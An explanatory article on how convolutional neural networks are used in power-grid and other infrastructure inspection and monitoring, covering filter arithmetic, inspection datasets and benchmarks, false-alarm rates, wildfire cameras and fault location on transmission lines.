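# Convolutional neural networks in the electric grid and other critical infrastructure: uses, attack surface and assurance

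## How a convolutional network works, and how a grid is watched and run

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that slides small learned filters over an image or a signal to find local patterns. The idea dates from the 1980s, and since about 2012 CNNs have replaced hand-designed methods in most image processing. Electric utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure use CNNs to find cracked insulators in inspection photographs and smoke in fire-camera images. Researchers have also built many CNNs that classify faults from voltage and current recordings.

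Researchers have fooled these networks with inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice, planted hidden behaviour in them by tampering with training data, and copied them by sending queries and recording the outputs. How much these weaknesses matter for a power grid depends on what the network computes and where its output goes, which could be a maintenance list that an engineer reads the following week or a device that opens a circuit breaker.

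### A filter, worked by hand

Engineers often write voltage as a fraction of its normal value, so that 1.00 is normal and 0.60 is a serious dip. Suppose a sensor takes five readings in a row: 1.00, 1.00, 0.60, 0.60, 1.00. A filter is a short list of weights, here (−1, +1). The network multiplies the first reading by the first weight and the second reading by the second weight, then adds the products and records the sum. It then moves the filter one reading to the right and repeats the calculation.

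| Readings under the filter | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.00 | −1.00 + 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00, 0.60 | −1.00 + 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | −0.60 + 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.60, 1.00 | −0.60 + 1.00 | +0.40 |

The four results form a *feature map*, which is zero where the voltage holds steady, negative where the dip starts and positive where it ends. For a filter w of M weights and a signal x of N samples, the general rule is y(n) = w(0)·x(n) + w(1)·x(n+1) + … + w(M−1)·x(n+M−1), which gives N − M + 1 results. Stanković and Mandic (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified*, describe the filter as a template because, among stretches of signal of equal strength, the sum is largest where the signal has the template's shape. If the same dip comes an hour later, the same values appear an hour later in the map, so the network doesn't need a separate filter for every moment a dip might occur.

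Mathematical convolution, as in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), flips the filter end to end before sliding it, which would give 0, +0.40, 0, −0.40 here. CNNs skip the flip. This makes no difference in practice, since training can learn a filter as easily as its mirror image.

The network then applies a *nonlinearity* to each sum, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the map above, ReLU changes the −0.40 to zero, so the filter (−1, +1) now marks only the end of the dip. Marking the start takes a second filter, (+1, −1), which is one reason a layer has many filters. The network also adds a constant, the bias, before the ReLU. With a bias of −0.10, the recovery still gives 0.30, while a flicker of 0.02 gives zero. Without a nonlinearity, stacking layers would be pointless, because two linear filters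 in succession are equivalent to one longer linear filter.

*Pooling* then shrinks the map. Max pooling, the common kind, keeps only the largest number in each small window, so with windows of two samples, 0, 0, 0, 0.40 becomes 0, 0.40. The shorter map still shows that the voltage recovered towards the end, but no longer at which sample. Losing that detail is acceptable when classifying an event but a problem when timing it. The next layer slides its own filters over the pooled maps from all the previous layer's filters, so a single filter can respond to a whole dip, a fall followed by a rise.

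### Where the weights come from

A computer can learn the filter (−1, +1) from an example. Suppose an engineer knows the desired output, 0, −0.40, 0, +0.40, but not the filter, and starts from (0, 0). Every result is then zero, and the squared errors add up to 0.32. The *gradient* is the rate at which this error changes as each weight changes. It is +0.32 for the first weight and −0.32 for the second, so lowering the first and raising the second reduces the error. *Gradient descent* takes a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.5, the filter becomes (−0.16, +0.16) and the error falls to about 0.23. After twenty steps, the filter is roughly (−0.97, +0.97). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) runs the same exercise on a 6-by-8-pixel picture, starting from random weights and aiming at the filter (+1, −1). After ten steps, the weights are 1.05 and −0.92.

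A working network may have millions of weights, and nobody knows what its feature maps ought to contain, so people supply only the right final answer for each training example. Back-propagation computes the gradient for every weight, starting at the output and moving back through the layers.

The last layers, which connect every input to every output, condense the feature maps into one number per class, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into positive shares that add up to one. If the numbers are 2.0 for "cracked insulator", 0.5 for "intact insulator" and −1.0 for "no insulator", softmax raises e to each of them and divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 after rounding. A standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of the true class's share, which is 0.24 if the insulator is cracked and 1.74 if it is intact. Training adjusts the weights to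 reduce this error across all the training examples.

The 0.79 may not be a 79% chance of a crack. The shares must add up to one, so the network will divide them among its three classes even if the photograph shows a bird's nest, which is not one of those classes.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed and the network only computes answers for new inputs, which is called *inference*. Inference takes far less computing than training and can run on a small device in a substation or on a drone. Few utilities have enough photographs of broken parts to train a large network from scratch, so a common shortcut is *transfer learning*. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes this as repurposing the final layers of an existing model for a related problem. The utility then relies on someone else's earlier layers and training data.

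### From voltages to photographs

A grey photograph is a grid of brightness values, and a filter is a smaller grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The filter slides across and down the photograph, and at each position the network multiplies each weight by the brightness value beneath it and adds the results. One classic filter has the rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1). Its sum is zero over plain sky and far from zero along the side of a pole, where brightness changes from left to right. A colour photograph has three layers of values, red, green and blue, so a 3 by 3 filter needs 27 weights and a bias.

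A convolutional layer needs far fewer weights than a layer that connects every pixel to every unit, because each filter applies the same weights everywhere in the picture. Sixty-four colour filters have 1,792 weights and biases in total. *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates that connecting every pixel of a one-megapixel picture to a thousand units would take a billion weights.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that filters in the early layers of trained networks tend to look like edge detectors, while those in later layers respond to shapes closer to whole objects. They also point out that sliding a filter copes with an object that moves sideways in the picture, but not with one that turns or changes size. This matters for inspection because an insulator seen from a new angle, or from twice the distance, produces different feature maps.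 The network will handle it well only if the training photographs were varied enough.

What comes out of the last layer depends on the task:

- *Classification* gives one answer for the whole picture, such as "damaged insulator present".
- *Object detection* gives a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user sets the score below which to ignore a rectangle.
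- *Segmentation* gives a class for every pixel. Semantic segmentation separates vegetation from conductor; instance segmentation also separates one insulator from the next.

A crew that has to climb a tower wants at least a rectangle marking the fault's location in the photograph. Measuring the gap between a branch and a wire takes something like a pixel outline of each, and outlines are much more work for the people who label training photographs.

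### Other kinds of network

Utilities and researchers also use other model designs. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory (LSTM) network. A graph network passes numbers along the links between connected points, which suits a grid of substations and lines. A transformer compares every element of its input, such as a word or a patch of a photograph, with every other. A large language model (LLM) is a very large transformer, trained mainly on text, that produces its answer one piece at a time.

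Gammelli and colleagues note that transformers lack the built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related, so they typically need more training data than CNNs to do as well. With enough data, transformers can do better, and many newer image systems use them alone or combined with CNNs.

Findings about CNNs that depend only on how the models are trained should also hold for these relatives. All of them get their weights from examples, usually by gradient descent, so any of them can fail on data unlike its training examples, and whoever controls those examples has some control over the model. Anyone who holds the weights can compute the gradient of the error with respect to the *input* rather than the weights, and so find which small changes to a photograph or a measurement would increase the error most. An attacker can also copy a model through its answers, whether or not it uses convolution.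 But how large a change an attack needs, how often it works, and whether an alteration made against one model also works against a second all vary with the design and the data, so a success rate measured on a CNN is weak evidence about the rate for a transformer.

### From the generator to the customer

A power station generates electricity, and a transformer beside it raises the voltage for transmission, which reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires. Ten times the voltage delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, and because the heat loss is proportional to the square of the current, it falls to a hundredth. Transmission lines carry the power to substations. These contain transformers that step the voltage up or down, along with switching, protection and control equipment, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide to electricity delivery. Distribution lines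 then carry the power to homes and businesses.

Inspection photographs show the lines, towers, transformers and circuit breakers along this route. Grid operators must also balance generation and consumption from moment to moment, which requires measurements rather than photographs.

### From the sensor to the control room

In a substation, instrument transformers scale thousands of volts and amperes down to levels that electronics can handle. Several kinds of equipment use these signals, at very different speeds.

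The *protective relay* is the fastest. It compares current and voltage with preset limits, and when it detects a fault, such as a tree across a line, it trips a circuit breaker, usually within a fraction of a second. It does this locally, without a command from the control room.

*Supervisory control and data acquisition* (SCADA) is the system through which a control room reads remote equipment and sends it commands. A device in the substation, called the remote terminal unit, gathers readings and breaker positions, and the control room typically collects them every few seconds. An operator can also use SCADA to open a breaker a hundred kilometres away.

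*Phasor measurement units* (PMUs) report the size and phase angle of the alternating voltage and current, commonly 30 or 60 times a second, with a precise time stamp. The time stamp is essential because differences in angle between distant places show how power flows between them. On a 60-hertz grid, a clock error of 46 millionths of a second shifts the measured angle by one degree.

*Smart meters* sit at the customer's end and are much slower. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a staff report from the US energy regulator, defines an advanced meter as one that records use at least hourly and sends the data at least daily. By that definition, 128.4 million of the 167.2 million US meters (76.8%) were advanced at the end of 2023. Coverage ranged from 25.4% in New England to 90.1% in the group of states around Texas.

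These readings never quite agree. Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two take it out, and the meters show 100 megawatts in, and 60 and 45 out. More power can't leave than enters, so at least one meter is wrong. *State estimation* finds the physically possible set of voltages and flows that is closest to the measurements. It does this by minimizing the sum of squared differences, with more weight on the more accurate instruments. If all three meters are equally trustworthy, the estimates are 101.7 megawatts in, and 58.3 and 43.3 out. A reading far from its estimate suggests a broken sensor, but this check can't detect false readings that are consistent with each other.

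Researchers have plenty of data to train on. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, list SCADA, PMU and smart-meter data, along with the large amount of data that engineers produce by simulation. Simulation can supply thousands of faults that might not occur on a real line in decades, but a network trained on simulated data is exposed only to the noise and irregularities that someone thought to simulate.

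### Where the models run

Relays, remote terminal units and SCADA are part of *operational technology* (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Office machines, e-mail and billing are information technology (IT). Engineers often use the Purdue model to arrange the two in levels, with field devices at the bottom and business networks at the top. The table follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies.

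| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers, including remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
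| 3 | Site-wide systems and historians (archives of measurements) | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving workflows; analysing OT data together with IT data |

According to CISA, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5. CISA's list includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where models could run, not necessarily where they already do.

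Inspection photographs don't fit neatly into this stack of levels. Drones take them outside the control network, and they would normally go to office computers or a vendor's cloud service, at the top of the stack or outside it. A wrong result there would go into a queue of repair jobs. A fault classifier inside a relay, however, would sit at level 1, where its output could move a breaker before anyone saw it.

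The level does not determine who knows what is inside the model. Stewart and colleagues describe three ways utilities adopt AI: building it, buying a product that contains it, or installing a field device, such as a smart meter, with AI built in. Smaller utilities mostly buy, so they may own a CNN without having seen its training data or weights, and sometimes without knowing that it is a CNN.

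## Reading images of lines, substations, fires and other infrastructure

### One inspection, from flight plan to repair order

On 3 February 2026, a drone from the Florida company Censys Technologies flew along 77.7 miles of high-voltage line in under two and a half hours. According to the trade magazine POWER, the crew had spent eight hours surveying the site and another 13 planning the route, launch sites and airspace and assessing the risks to people below. The drone collected 95 gigabytes of photographs and 45 gigabytes of laser measurements. This account rests on the company's own statements, including its claim that such a flight costs roughly a quarter as much as older methods.

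A fast flight along a power line corridor is good for checking trees, but finding a rusty shackle takes consistent close-ups. *InsPLAD* (Vieira e Silva, Felix and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol developed with a power company for photographing a 500-kilovolt line in north-eastern Brazil. The pilot first photographs the tower's number plate from 10 to 15 metres away, then each component from a set angle and distance. For each insulator, the pilot takes one wide picture and at least four close ones.

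The photographs then usually go through two networks. The first, a component detector, draws a rectangle around each part. The second, a defect classifier, takes the image cropped to each rectangle and labels it as normal or as showing a known defect. Errors at the two stages compound. If the detector finds 95 of 100 cracked insulators and the classifier recognizes 95% of those, only about 90 reach a person. Researchers mostly test the two stages separately, so their published scores don't show the combined loss.

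A reviewer checks the flagged pictures, discards the false alarms and grades the rest by severity. An engineer then decides whether to send a crew now, add the job to planned maintenance or look again later. The repair order has to name the right tower, which is hard when there are thousands of nearly identical pictures. Buzz Solutions, which sells inspection software to utilities, reported in January 2026 that it had added a function that matches pictures to structures by location data and another that scores the quality of a pilot's photographs.

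Drone inspection doesn't always involve a neural network. PSEG's *Using Drones To Help Strengthen Reliability and Safety Across New Jersey* (2026) describes drones finding damaged insulators and loose hardware in time for planned repairs, but doesn't mention AI.

### Insulators and fittings

An insulator holds the live wire away from the steel tower, and shackles, yokes and similar fittings carry the load. A missing glass cap shortens the insulating path, and rust weakens the metal.

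For years researchers had few pictures of power line components or their defects. The open insulator collection in *Review of data analysis in vision inspection of power lines* (2020) has 848 images, but Vieira e Silva and colleagues report that 248 of them were made by pasting a broken insulator onto a new background. Their own public dataset, InsPLAD, has 10,607 drone photographs of 226 towers, with 28,933 labelled components of 17 types, but only 402 defective examples, spread over five component types. Operators repair faults soon after finding them, so well-maintained lines provide few pictures of defects for training.

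The InsPLAD team tested models on three tasks:

| Task | Models compared | Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the components | Seven CNN detectors | Box AP | DetectoRS, 0.721 | YOLOv3, 0.546 |
| Recognize known defects | Three CNNs, a transformer and one other design | Balanced accuracy | EfficientNet (a CNN), 0.954 | ResNeXt (a CNN), 0.789 |
| Spot anything abnormal, after training on normal parts only | Four anomaly detectors | AUROC | DifferNet, 0.905 | Autoencoder, 0.572 |

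*Box AP* (average precision) combines precision, the share of detections that are real, with recall, the share of real objects found. A detection counts only if its rectangle overlaps the true one closely enough, and the score averages results over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. The best score with only 50% overlap required was 0.891, which is probably more relevant here because a loose rectangle is good enough for cutting out a part.

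Scores varied widely between parts, which the average doesn't show. DetectoRS scored 0.990 on number plates and 0.248 on one type of insulator shackle. Vieira e Silva and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the number of training examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the detector had only 198 number plates to learn from. Number plates are also large, flat and much alike, which may make them easier to detect.

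*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of sound parts labelled correctly and the share of defective parts labelled correctly. It matters because the test set for one fitting, the yoke suspension, had 5,742 normal pictures and 20 rusty ones. A model that labelled everything normal would have an ordinary accuracy of 99.7% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. But with only 20 rusty examples, one extra miss lowers balanced accuracy by 2.5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

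*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The anomaly detectors seem to have done worse than the best classifiers, but they can in principle flag kinds of damage that nobody has catalogued.

The models made some mistakes that a person wouldn't. EfficientNet labelled a glass insulator as undamaged although three caps were missing, probably because the photograph showed it at an angle. DetectoRS failed to detect four components in one picture, two of which were in plain view but darker than usual.

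### Unfamiliar towers

Utilities want to know how well a model will work on a line that wasn't in its training data. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), from a research institute of the Chinese utility State Grid, tested this using InsPLAD's pictures. The team trained ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, several times, each time dividing the pictures differently between training and testing. The scores below are the model's recall averaged over six classes: five kinds of defect and "good".

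| What the training and test pictures had in common | Average recall |
|---|---|
| The same towers, and some of the same photographs | 94.6% |
| The same towers, but different photographs | 96.7% |
| Nothing; nine unseen towers (three training runs) | 68.5% to 72.3% |
| Nothing; 14 other unseen towers (three training runs) | 94.6% to 95.6% |

On the nine towers, recall for birds' nests was 62% in the first run, down from 97% on familiar towers. Part of the drop in the average is an artefact of one rare class of damage with very few test pictures. That class went from 100% to zero, which alone lowered the average by almost 17 points because every class counts equally. The 14-tower result suggests that the network can cope with new towers, but a utility that had run only one of these two tests would have misjudged how much the result can vary.

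This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Nobody had altered these pictures to cause errors. A new fitting design, a different camera, low sun, wet glass or snow can have the same effect.

Leaving the input image size at its default could hurt a utility's results more than choosing the wrong network. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the cut-outs to 224 pixels a side, a common default, ResNet-50 labelled most of the rusty parts as good. At 448 pixels, its average recall over seven classes rose from 57% to 81%.

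### Transformers and vision-language models

Transformers now perform about as well as CNNs on this task. In the InsPLAD tests, the Swin Transformer had a balanced accuracy of 0.951, almost the same as EfficientNet's, and it was the best model on three of the five component types.

*Vision-language models* (VLMs), the newer alternative, take a picture and a written question, and reply in text. When Zhang and colleagues asked seven VLMs with no special training whether parts were normal or defective, the results were poor. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best, labelled 40% of the defective parts as normal. InternVL3.5-2B, a small model, reported defects in 70% of the normal parts.

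Qwen improved greatly after training on inspection pictures, with misses falling to 5.1% and false alarms to 0.6%. Its balanced accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 97.2% for Swin and 96.5% for ResNet-50. All three accuracies are probably inflated, because nearly 98% of the test items came from source photographs that had also supplied training items. On the 14 unseen towers, ResNet-50 averaged 95.1% and Qwen 90.9%, and one of Qwen's three training runs scored 83.7%.

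So models like InternVL are not yet accurate enough to justify replacing convolutional networks, and they are much slower. On the same kind of graphics card, ResNet-50 processed about 750 images a second and an InternVL model processed about 1.5. Zhang and colleagues measured the two speeds differently, but that can hardly explain a 500-fold gap.

An advantage of VLMs is that they can take instructions in plain text. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs a written decision tree for telling defects apart, and without it the models labelled practically every part as good. They conclude that an operator could add a new defect category by editing the text. That would be valuable when defects are too rare to train on, but in their experiment they only removed and restored the definitions of known defects.

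### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a utility takes 100,000 photographs and 500 of them show a defect. Its model has a recall of 95% and raises a false alarm on 2% of the photographs without defects.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| No defect | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 2,465 alarms are real, which is a precision of about 19%. The model is right about 98% of the photographs, and yet four out of five alarms are false, because sound equipment is so much more common than damaged equipment. (A program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.5% of the time.)

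Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on a real line. In the normal-or-defective test that Zhang and colleagues used, 38% of the pictures showed defects. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 97% of the alarms in that test would be real.

A precision of 19% can still save a lot of work. At a minute per picture, a reviewer can check the alarms in 41 hours instead of spending 1,667 hours on every picture. The 25 missed defects are the bigger worry, because nobody will look for them again until the next inspection.

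The utility can catch more defects by accepting more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile also depends on how common defects are. Zhang and colleagues compared the small InternVL model, which raised false alarms on 70% of normal parts but labelled no defective part as normal, with a larger one that raised hardly any false alarms and missed 63% of the defects. Among 10,000 parts with 100 defects, the small model would avoid 63 misses at the price of about 6,900 extra false alarms. It is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 109 false alarms. On their test set, with so many more defects, the break-even point was 1.8. (Both figures count as free the parts that a model declined to judge, which for the small model included a fifth of the defective ones.)

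Zhang and colleagues consider a ratio above 100 unrealistic for routine work. They are surely right if each false alarm sends a crew up a tower. But if a reviewer can check each one in a minute, 109 of them take less than two hours, which is a far smaller loss than a dropped conductor.

### Poles

Distribution poles are shorter than transmission towers but far more numerous. A model for poles is used to detect defects such as splits in the wood, broken crossarms and a pronounced lean. A positive result normally leads to a closer inspection before anyone replaces the pole.

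ComEd, the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, began a pilot in 2025 that uses drones and AI to search for damaged poles. According to CBS News' *ComEd's pilot program uses drones, AI to search for damaged power poles* (2026), some say it makes problem poles easier to address. That opinion doesn't show how many damaged poles the system finds.

ENWIN, in Windsor, Ontario, is trying a cheaper way to photograph utility poles. According to AM800 CKLW's *ENWIN launches AI-assisted utility pole inspection pilot*, a vehicle with cameras will photograph about 1,000 poles from public roads, and software from the South Korean company Neural D will assess them. ENWIN plans to compare the results with its records and with inspections on the ground. That is the right comparison, because checking only the poles the software flags would not reveal what it missed.

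Some of the limits are unrelated to the model. The vehicle can't reach poles in backyards, and photographs can't show rot inside the wood. ENWIN's inspectors drill into poles to measure the rot and will continue to do so.

### Vegetation clearance

A branch that touches a high-voltage line can cause an outage or start a fire, so utilities pay crews to cut trees back. To decide where to send the crews, utilities need to know how close the trees are to the wires.

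On the Florida flight, the drone measured the clearance between vegetation and wires with LiDAR, which times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. A trained model or hand-written rules can sort the points into ground, wire and vegetation, and software then uses geometry to find the shortest distance from vegetation to wire. POWER reports that the clearance analysis was ready in under five hours. A segmentation network can outline vegetation in ordinary photographs, but recovering the distance takes overlapping pictures from several positions. Wires also sag as they heat up, so a gap that is wide enough on a cool February morning may be too small on a hot August afternoon.

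Satellites cover more ground in less detail. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, uses satellite analysis from Overstory. PG&E's vice president for wildfire mitigation told Scientific American that fires suspected to have been triggered by vegetation fell by nearly 50% from 2024 to 2025. This is the utility's own figure for a single year, and weather or extra tree-cutting could account for some of the fall. Satellite images arrive too infrequently for live warnings. People review Overstory's suggestions before anyone acts on them.

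### Heat in substations and solar panels

A loose or corroded connection has more electrical resistance than a good one, so it gets hotter. A thermal camera records an image in which each pixel represents a temperature. A detector can find the bushing or connector in the image, and software can then compare its temperature with that of the matching parts on the other two phases, which carry similar currents in similar weather. If one is much hotter, someone schedules a repair.

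The comparison is necessary because temperature alone can mislead. A bad joint at half load produces only a quarter of the heat it does at full load and may look normal on a mild night, and wind cools it further. Shiny metal can also reflect the sun, which can look like a hot spot, or the cold sky, which can hide one.

Most claims about deployment come from vendors. Buzz Solutions says utilities use its system to watch substations around the clock for intruders and overheating equipment. It says it added thermal detection for pole transformers, lightning arrestors, insulators and bushings in 2025. It names Dominion Energy, the New York Power Authority, Ameren and American Electric Power as customers for its wider inspection platform. The company reports that its revenue grew fivefold in a year, but it does not report recall or a false-alarm rate.

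The same method suits solar farms. A cracked cell or failed diode leaves a warm patch on a panel, and a drone can photograph thousands of nearly identical panels. Dirt, shadow and reflections cause many of the false alarms. An undetected fault usually loses the owner a little electricity, so the operator can set the alarm threshold by comparing the value of that electricity with the price of a site visit.

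### Smoke cameras

Smoke detection, where minutes matter, is probably the most widely deployed of these image tasks. Cameras on towers and mountaintops scan the horizon, software flags possible smoke, and people check each detection before alerting anyone.

EPRI's *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness* (2022) describes a 2021 pilot of Pano AI cameras at PG&E and Portland General Electric. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, was the technical adviser. Each camera turned full circle once a minute and could see smoke up to about 25 miles away on a clear day. With two cameras, the software could locate a fire by finding where their lines of sight crossed. In tests with deliberately lit vegetation fires, the system detected 60% within four minutes of the first visible smoke and 85% within ten.

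The false-positive rate fell from 1.6% in late July to 0.37% in early October as the model improved. EPRI doesn't make clear whether this is the rate per rotation, but if it is, a camera would have gone from 23 false alarms a day to about five. Pano's staff filtered out industrial smoke, geyser plumes and dust. More than 90% of the fifty or so alerts that went on to the utilities were correct, which reflects the performance of the software and the staff together. EPRI mentions machine learning but not the type of network, so the model may not have been a CNN.

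Austin's city council approved a contract with Pano for the system on 5 October 2023 (Community Impact, *Austin Energy taps AI system to aid regional wildfire detection efforts*, 2023). On 29 August 2024, Austin Energy (2024) announced full deployment at 13 sites covering its 437-square-mile service area. Those sites have 26 cameras in total (The Daily Texan, *Austin Energy launches new AI wildfire detection system*, 2024). Alerts go to the utility and to local fire departments, which also use them for car and house fires. Austin Energy says the alerts help it decide whether to shut off power during a fire, so an image can affect grid operation within minutes, although a person still makes the decision.

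Much larger camera networks have followed. Pineda and Peterson (2026) report in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* that Arizona Public Service had nearly 40 active cameras in May 2026, with 71 planned by the end of the summer, and that Xcel Energy had 126 in Colorado. ALERTCalifornia, a statewide network, had about 1,240.

The evidence for the benefits varies in strength. A meteorologist at Arizona Public Service said the cameras give notice an average of about 45 minutes before the first emergency call. Pano says it detected 725 US wildfires in 2025, but that count doesn't show how many fires it missed or how many it detected only after someone had reported them. A more concrete example is from March 2026, when a camera picked up smoke in an Arizona forest, analysts ruled out cloud and dust, and firefighters contained the fire before it passed seven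 acres.

Pano charges around $50,000 per camera per year, so 71 cameras would cost about $3.6 million a year. The cameras are most useful in remote areas, because people in towns usually report fires quickly anyway. In hurricane-force winds like those in Los Angeles in 2025, early warning may not be enough to stop a fire.

### Railways, pipes, bridges and reactors

The same methods apply to other infrastructure, such as railways. Inspection trains photograph the track from above at speed, and a CNN can check the images for cracked rails and missing clips (the fasteners that hold the rail to the sleepers). Snow, leaves and loose stones can hide clips, making them hard to distinguish from missing ones. The railway may slow trains down until a crew has repaired a serious defect.

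In sewers, a camera on a small robot films the inside of the pipe, and an inspector traditionally watches the video and logs each crack, root and deposit. Water hides the bottom of the pipe from the camera, so no model can detect defects there from the video. Because one frame can show several defects, a sewer classifier usually gives each type a separate yes-or-no score. If the scores had to add up to one, a higher score for one defect would lower the scores for the others.

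Buried oil and gas pipelines need a different sensor, a device that travels through the pipe with the flow, magnetizes the steel and records where the magnetic field leaks out, for example where corrosion has thinned the wall. The readings are mapped by position along and around the pipe to form an image, from which a CNN can estimate the depth of the damage. The operator uses the estimate to decide where to dig, and each excavation then provides a direct measurement for checking the model.

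CODEBRIM, a public dataset for bridges, has 1,590 high-resolution images of cracks, crumbling concrete, salt deposits, and exposed and corroded reinforcement. Dams develop many of the same defects. Researchers are also trying VLMs for this kind of inspection. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) examines whether such models should run on the drone or elsewhere. It used 150 CODEBRIM images to study the effect of resolution, along with 70 frames of simulated power-line video. Resolution matters a great deal for concrete, because a crack a fraction of a millimetre wide can disappear when each pixel covers several millimetres.

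Nuclear plants use ultrasound to inspect welds. A probe sends pulses into the metal and records the echoes, and plotting them by position and arrival time gives an image in which a crack appears as a streak or arc. A CNN can search these images for the pattern, and a qualified inspector decides whether it is a flaw or a harmless echo from the shape of the weld. Real cracks in reactor welds are even rarer than broken insulators, so developers scan test blocks with deliberate flaws or insert recorded flaw echoes into clean scans. A network can therefore do well in tests on this data without ever having processed the echo of a crack that grew in service.

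## Reading measurements: faults, power quality, grid events and stability

Engineers can give a CNN voltage and current measurements as plotted images or as sequences of numbers. But utilities already analyze most of these signals with methods based on physics or fixed thresholds, so a CNN is worth installing only if it outperforms them.

### Laying out a signal for a filter

The simplest input is the waveform itself, and the network's filters slide along it in time. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, built a small network of this kind to classify faults on a simulated 90-kilovolt double line. Relays at eight points each supplied three voltages and three currents, so the network received 48 signals. Each first-layer filter had 240 weights and a bias, and spanned five samples of all 48 signals, or less than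 a millisecond at 6,400 samples a second. After two rounds of pooling, a filter in the third layer covered 32 samples, a quarter of a 50-hertz cycle. The network then averaged each feature map over time and converted the averages into one score per type of fault.

Another layout shows how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Software cuts the waveform into short, overlapping stretches and calculates the strength of each frequency in each stretch. Plotting these strengths with time across and frequency upwards gives a *spectrogram*. A steady 250-hertz distortion appears as a horizontal line, and a lightning surge as a brief vertical streak. A 20-millisecond stretch can separate frequencies only if they are at least about 50 hertz apart. Lengthening the stretch to 200 milliseconds reduces that gap to about 5 hertz but blurs the timing ten times as much. Wavelet transforms ease this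 trade-off by using short stretches for high frequencies and long ones for low.

A feature's vertical position matters more in a spectrogram than in a photograph. Lines at 250 and 750 hertz may have different causes, whereas a cracked insulator is the same defect at the top or bottom of a picture. Because a CNN applies the same filters at every height, heavy pooling can lose the difference between the two lines.

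To cover a whole region, the input can have one row for each PMU and one column for each moment. Ten seconds of voltage from 200 PMUs, at 30 reports a second, make a grid of 200 by 300. If the PMUs are listed alphabetically, neighbouring rows may come from PMUs a thousand kilometres apart, and a small filter would then combine unrelated readings. To avoid this, Shi, Foggo and Yu (2020), in *Power System Event Identification based on Deep Neural Network with Information Loading*, sorted the PMUs before training, using an algorithm that treats the sensors as points on a graph. A graph network doesn't have this problem because its inputs are connected by links instead of arranged in an order.

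### Finding a fault in milliseconds

Many transmission lines have a *distance relay*, which divides voltage by current to find the impedance between itself and the fault. If the line has a reactance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre and the relay measures 8 ohms, the fault is about 20 kilometres away. The relay trips the breaker if the fault is inside the zone it protects. Wind, solar and battery plants complicate the calculation because their inverters' fault currents differ from those of conventional generators. Researchers hope learned models will work better under these conditions.

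A CNN for fault diagnosis takes a few milliseconds of waveform and predicts the type of fault, such as phase A to ground, or its position on the line. Oelhaf and colleagues tested both tasks on 9,022 simulated faults. With 20 milliseconds of data, their CNN classified the faults with a macro-F1 of 0.999. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over all the classes, giving rare and common classes equal weight. Accuracy would be misleading here because a model that always predicted "no new fault" would be 89.7% accurate, with a macro-F1 of only about 0.09.

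Finding the position was much harder. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the line's length. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network without convolution.

| Method | Measurements | 20 ms window | 50 ms window |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | All eight relays | 9.65% | 9.09% |
| MLP | All eight relays | 10.20% | 9.92% |
| MLP | Two relays, one at each end | 19.65% | 19.62% |
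| MLP | One relay | 22.22% | 22.17% |
| Conventional | Two relays, one at each end | 2.74% | 1.57% |
| Conventional | One relay | 41.9% | 10.9% |

On a 50-kilometre line, the CNN would be off by almost five kilometres on average, and the conventional two-ended method by about 1.4 kilometres. The MLP with one relay had learned hardly anything about position. For comparison, always guessing the midpoint gives an average error of 25% of the line's length if faults are spread evenly.

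The conventional methods were given the line's electrical properties, the identity of the faulted line and the type of fault, and the figures above come from windows in which the current had settled. On the windows the networks used, which include the start of the fault, the two-ended method's error was 5.42%, still much lower than the CNN's, while the one-relay method's error was 156%, too high to be useful. Oelhaf and colleagues rightly say that the comparison isn't equal. But a utility knows roughly how long its lines are and what their impedance is, so the conventional methods would have much of that advantage in practice too.

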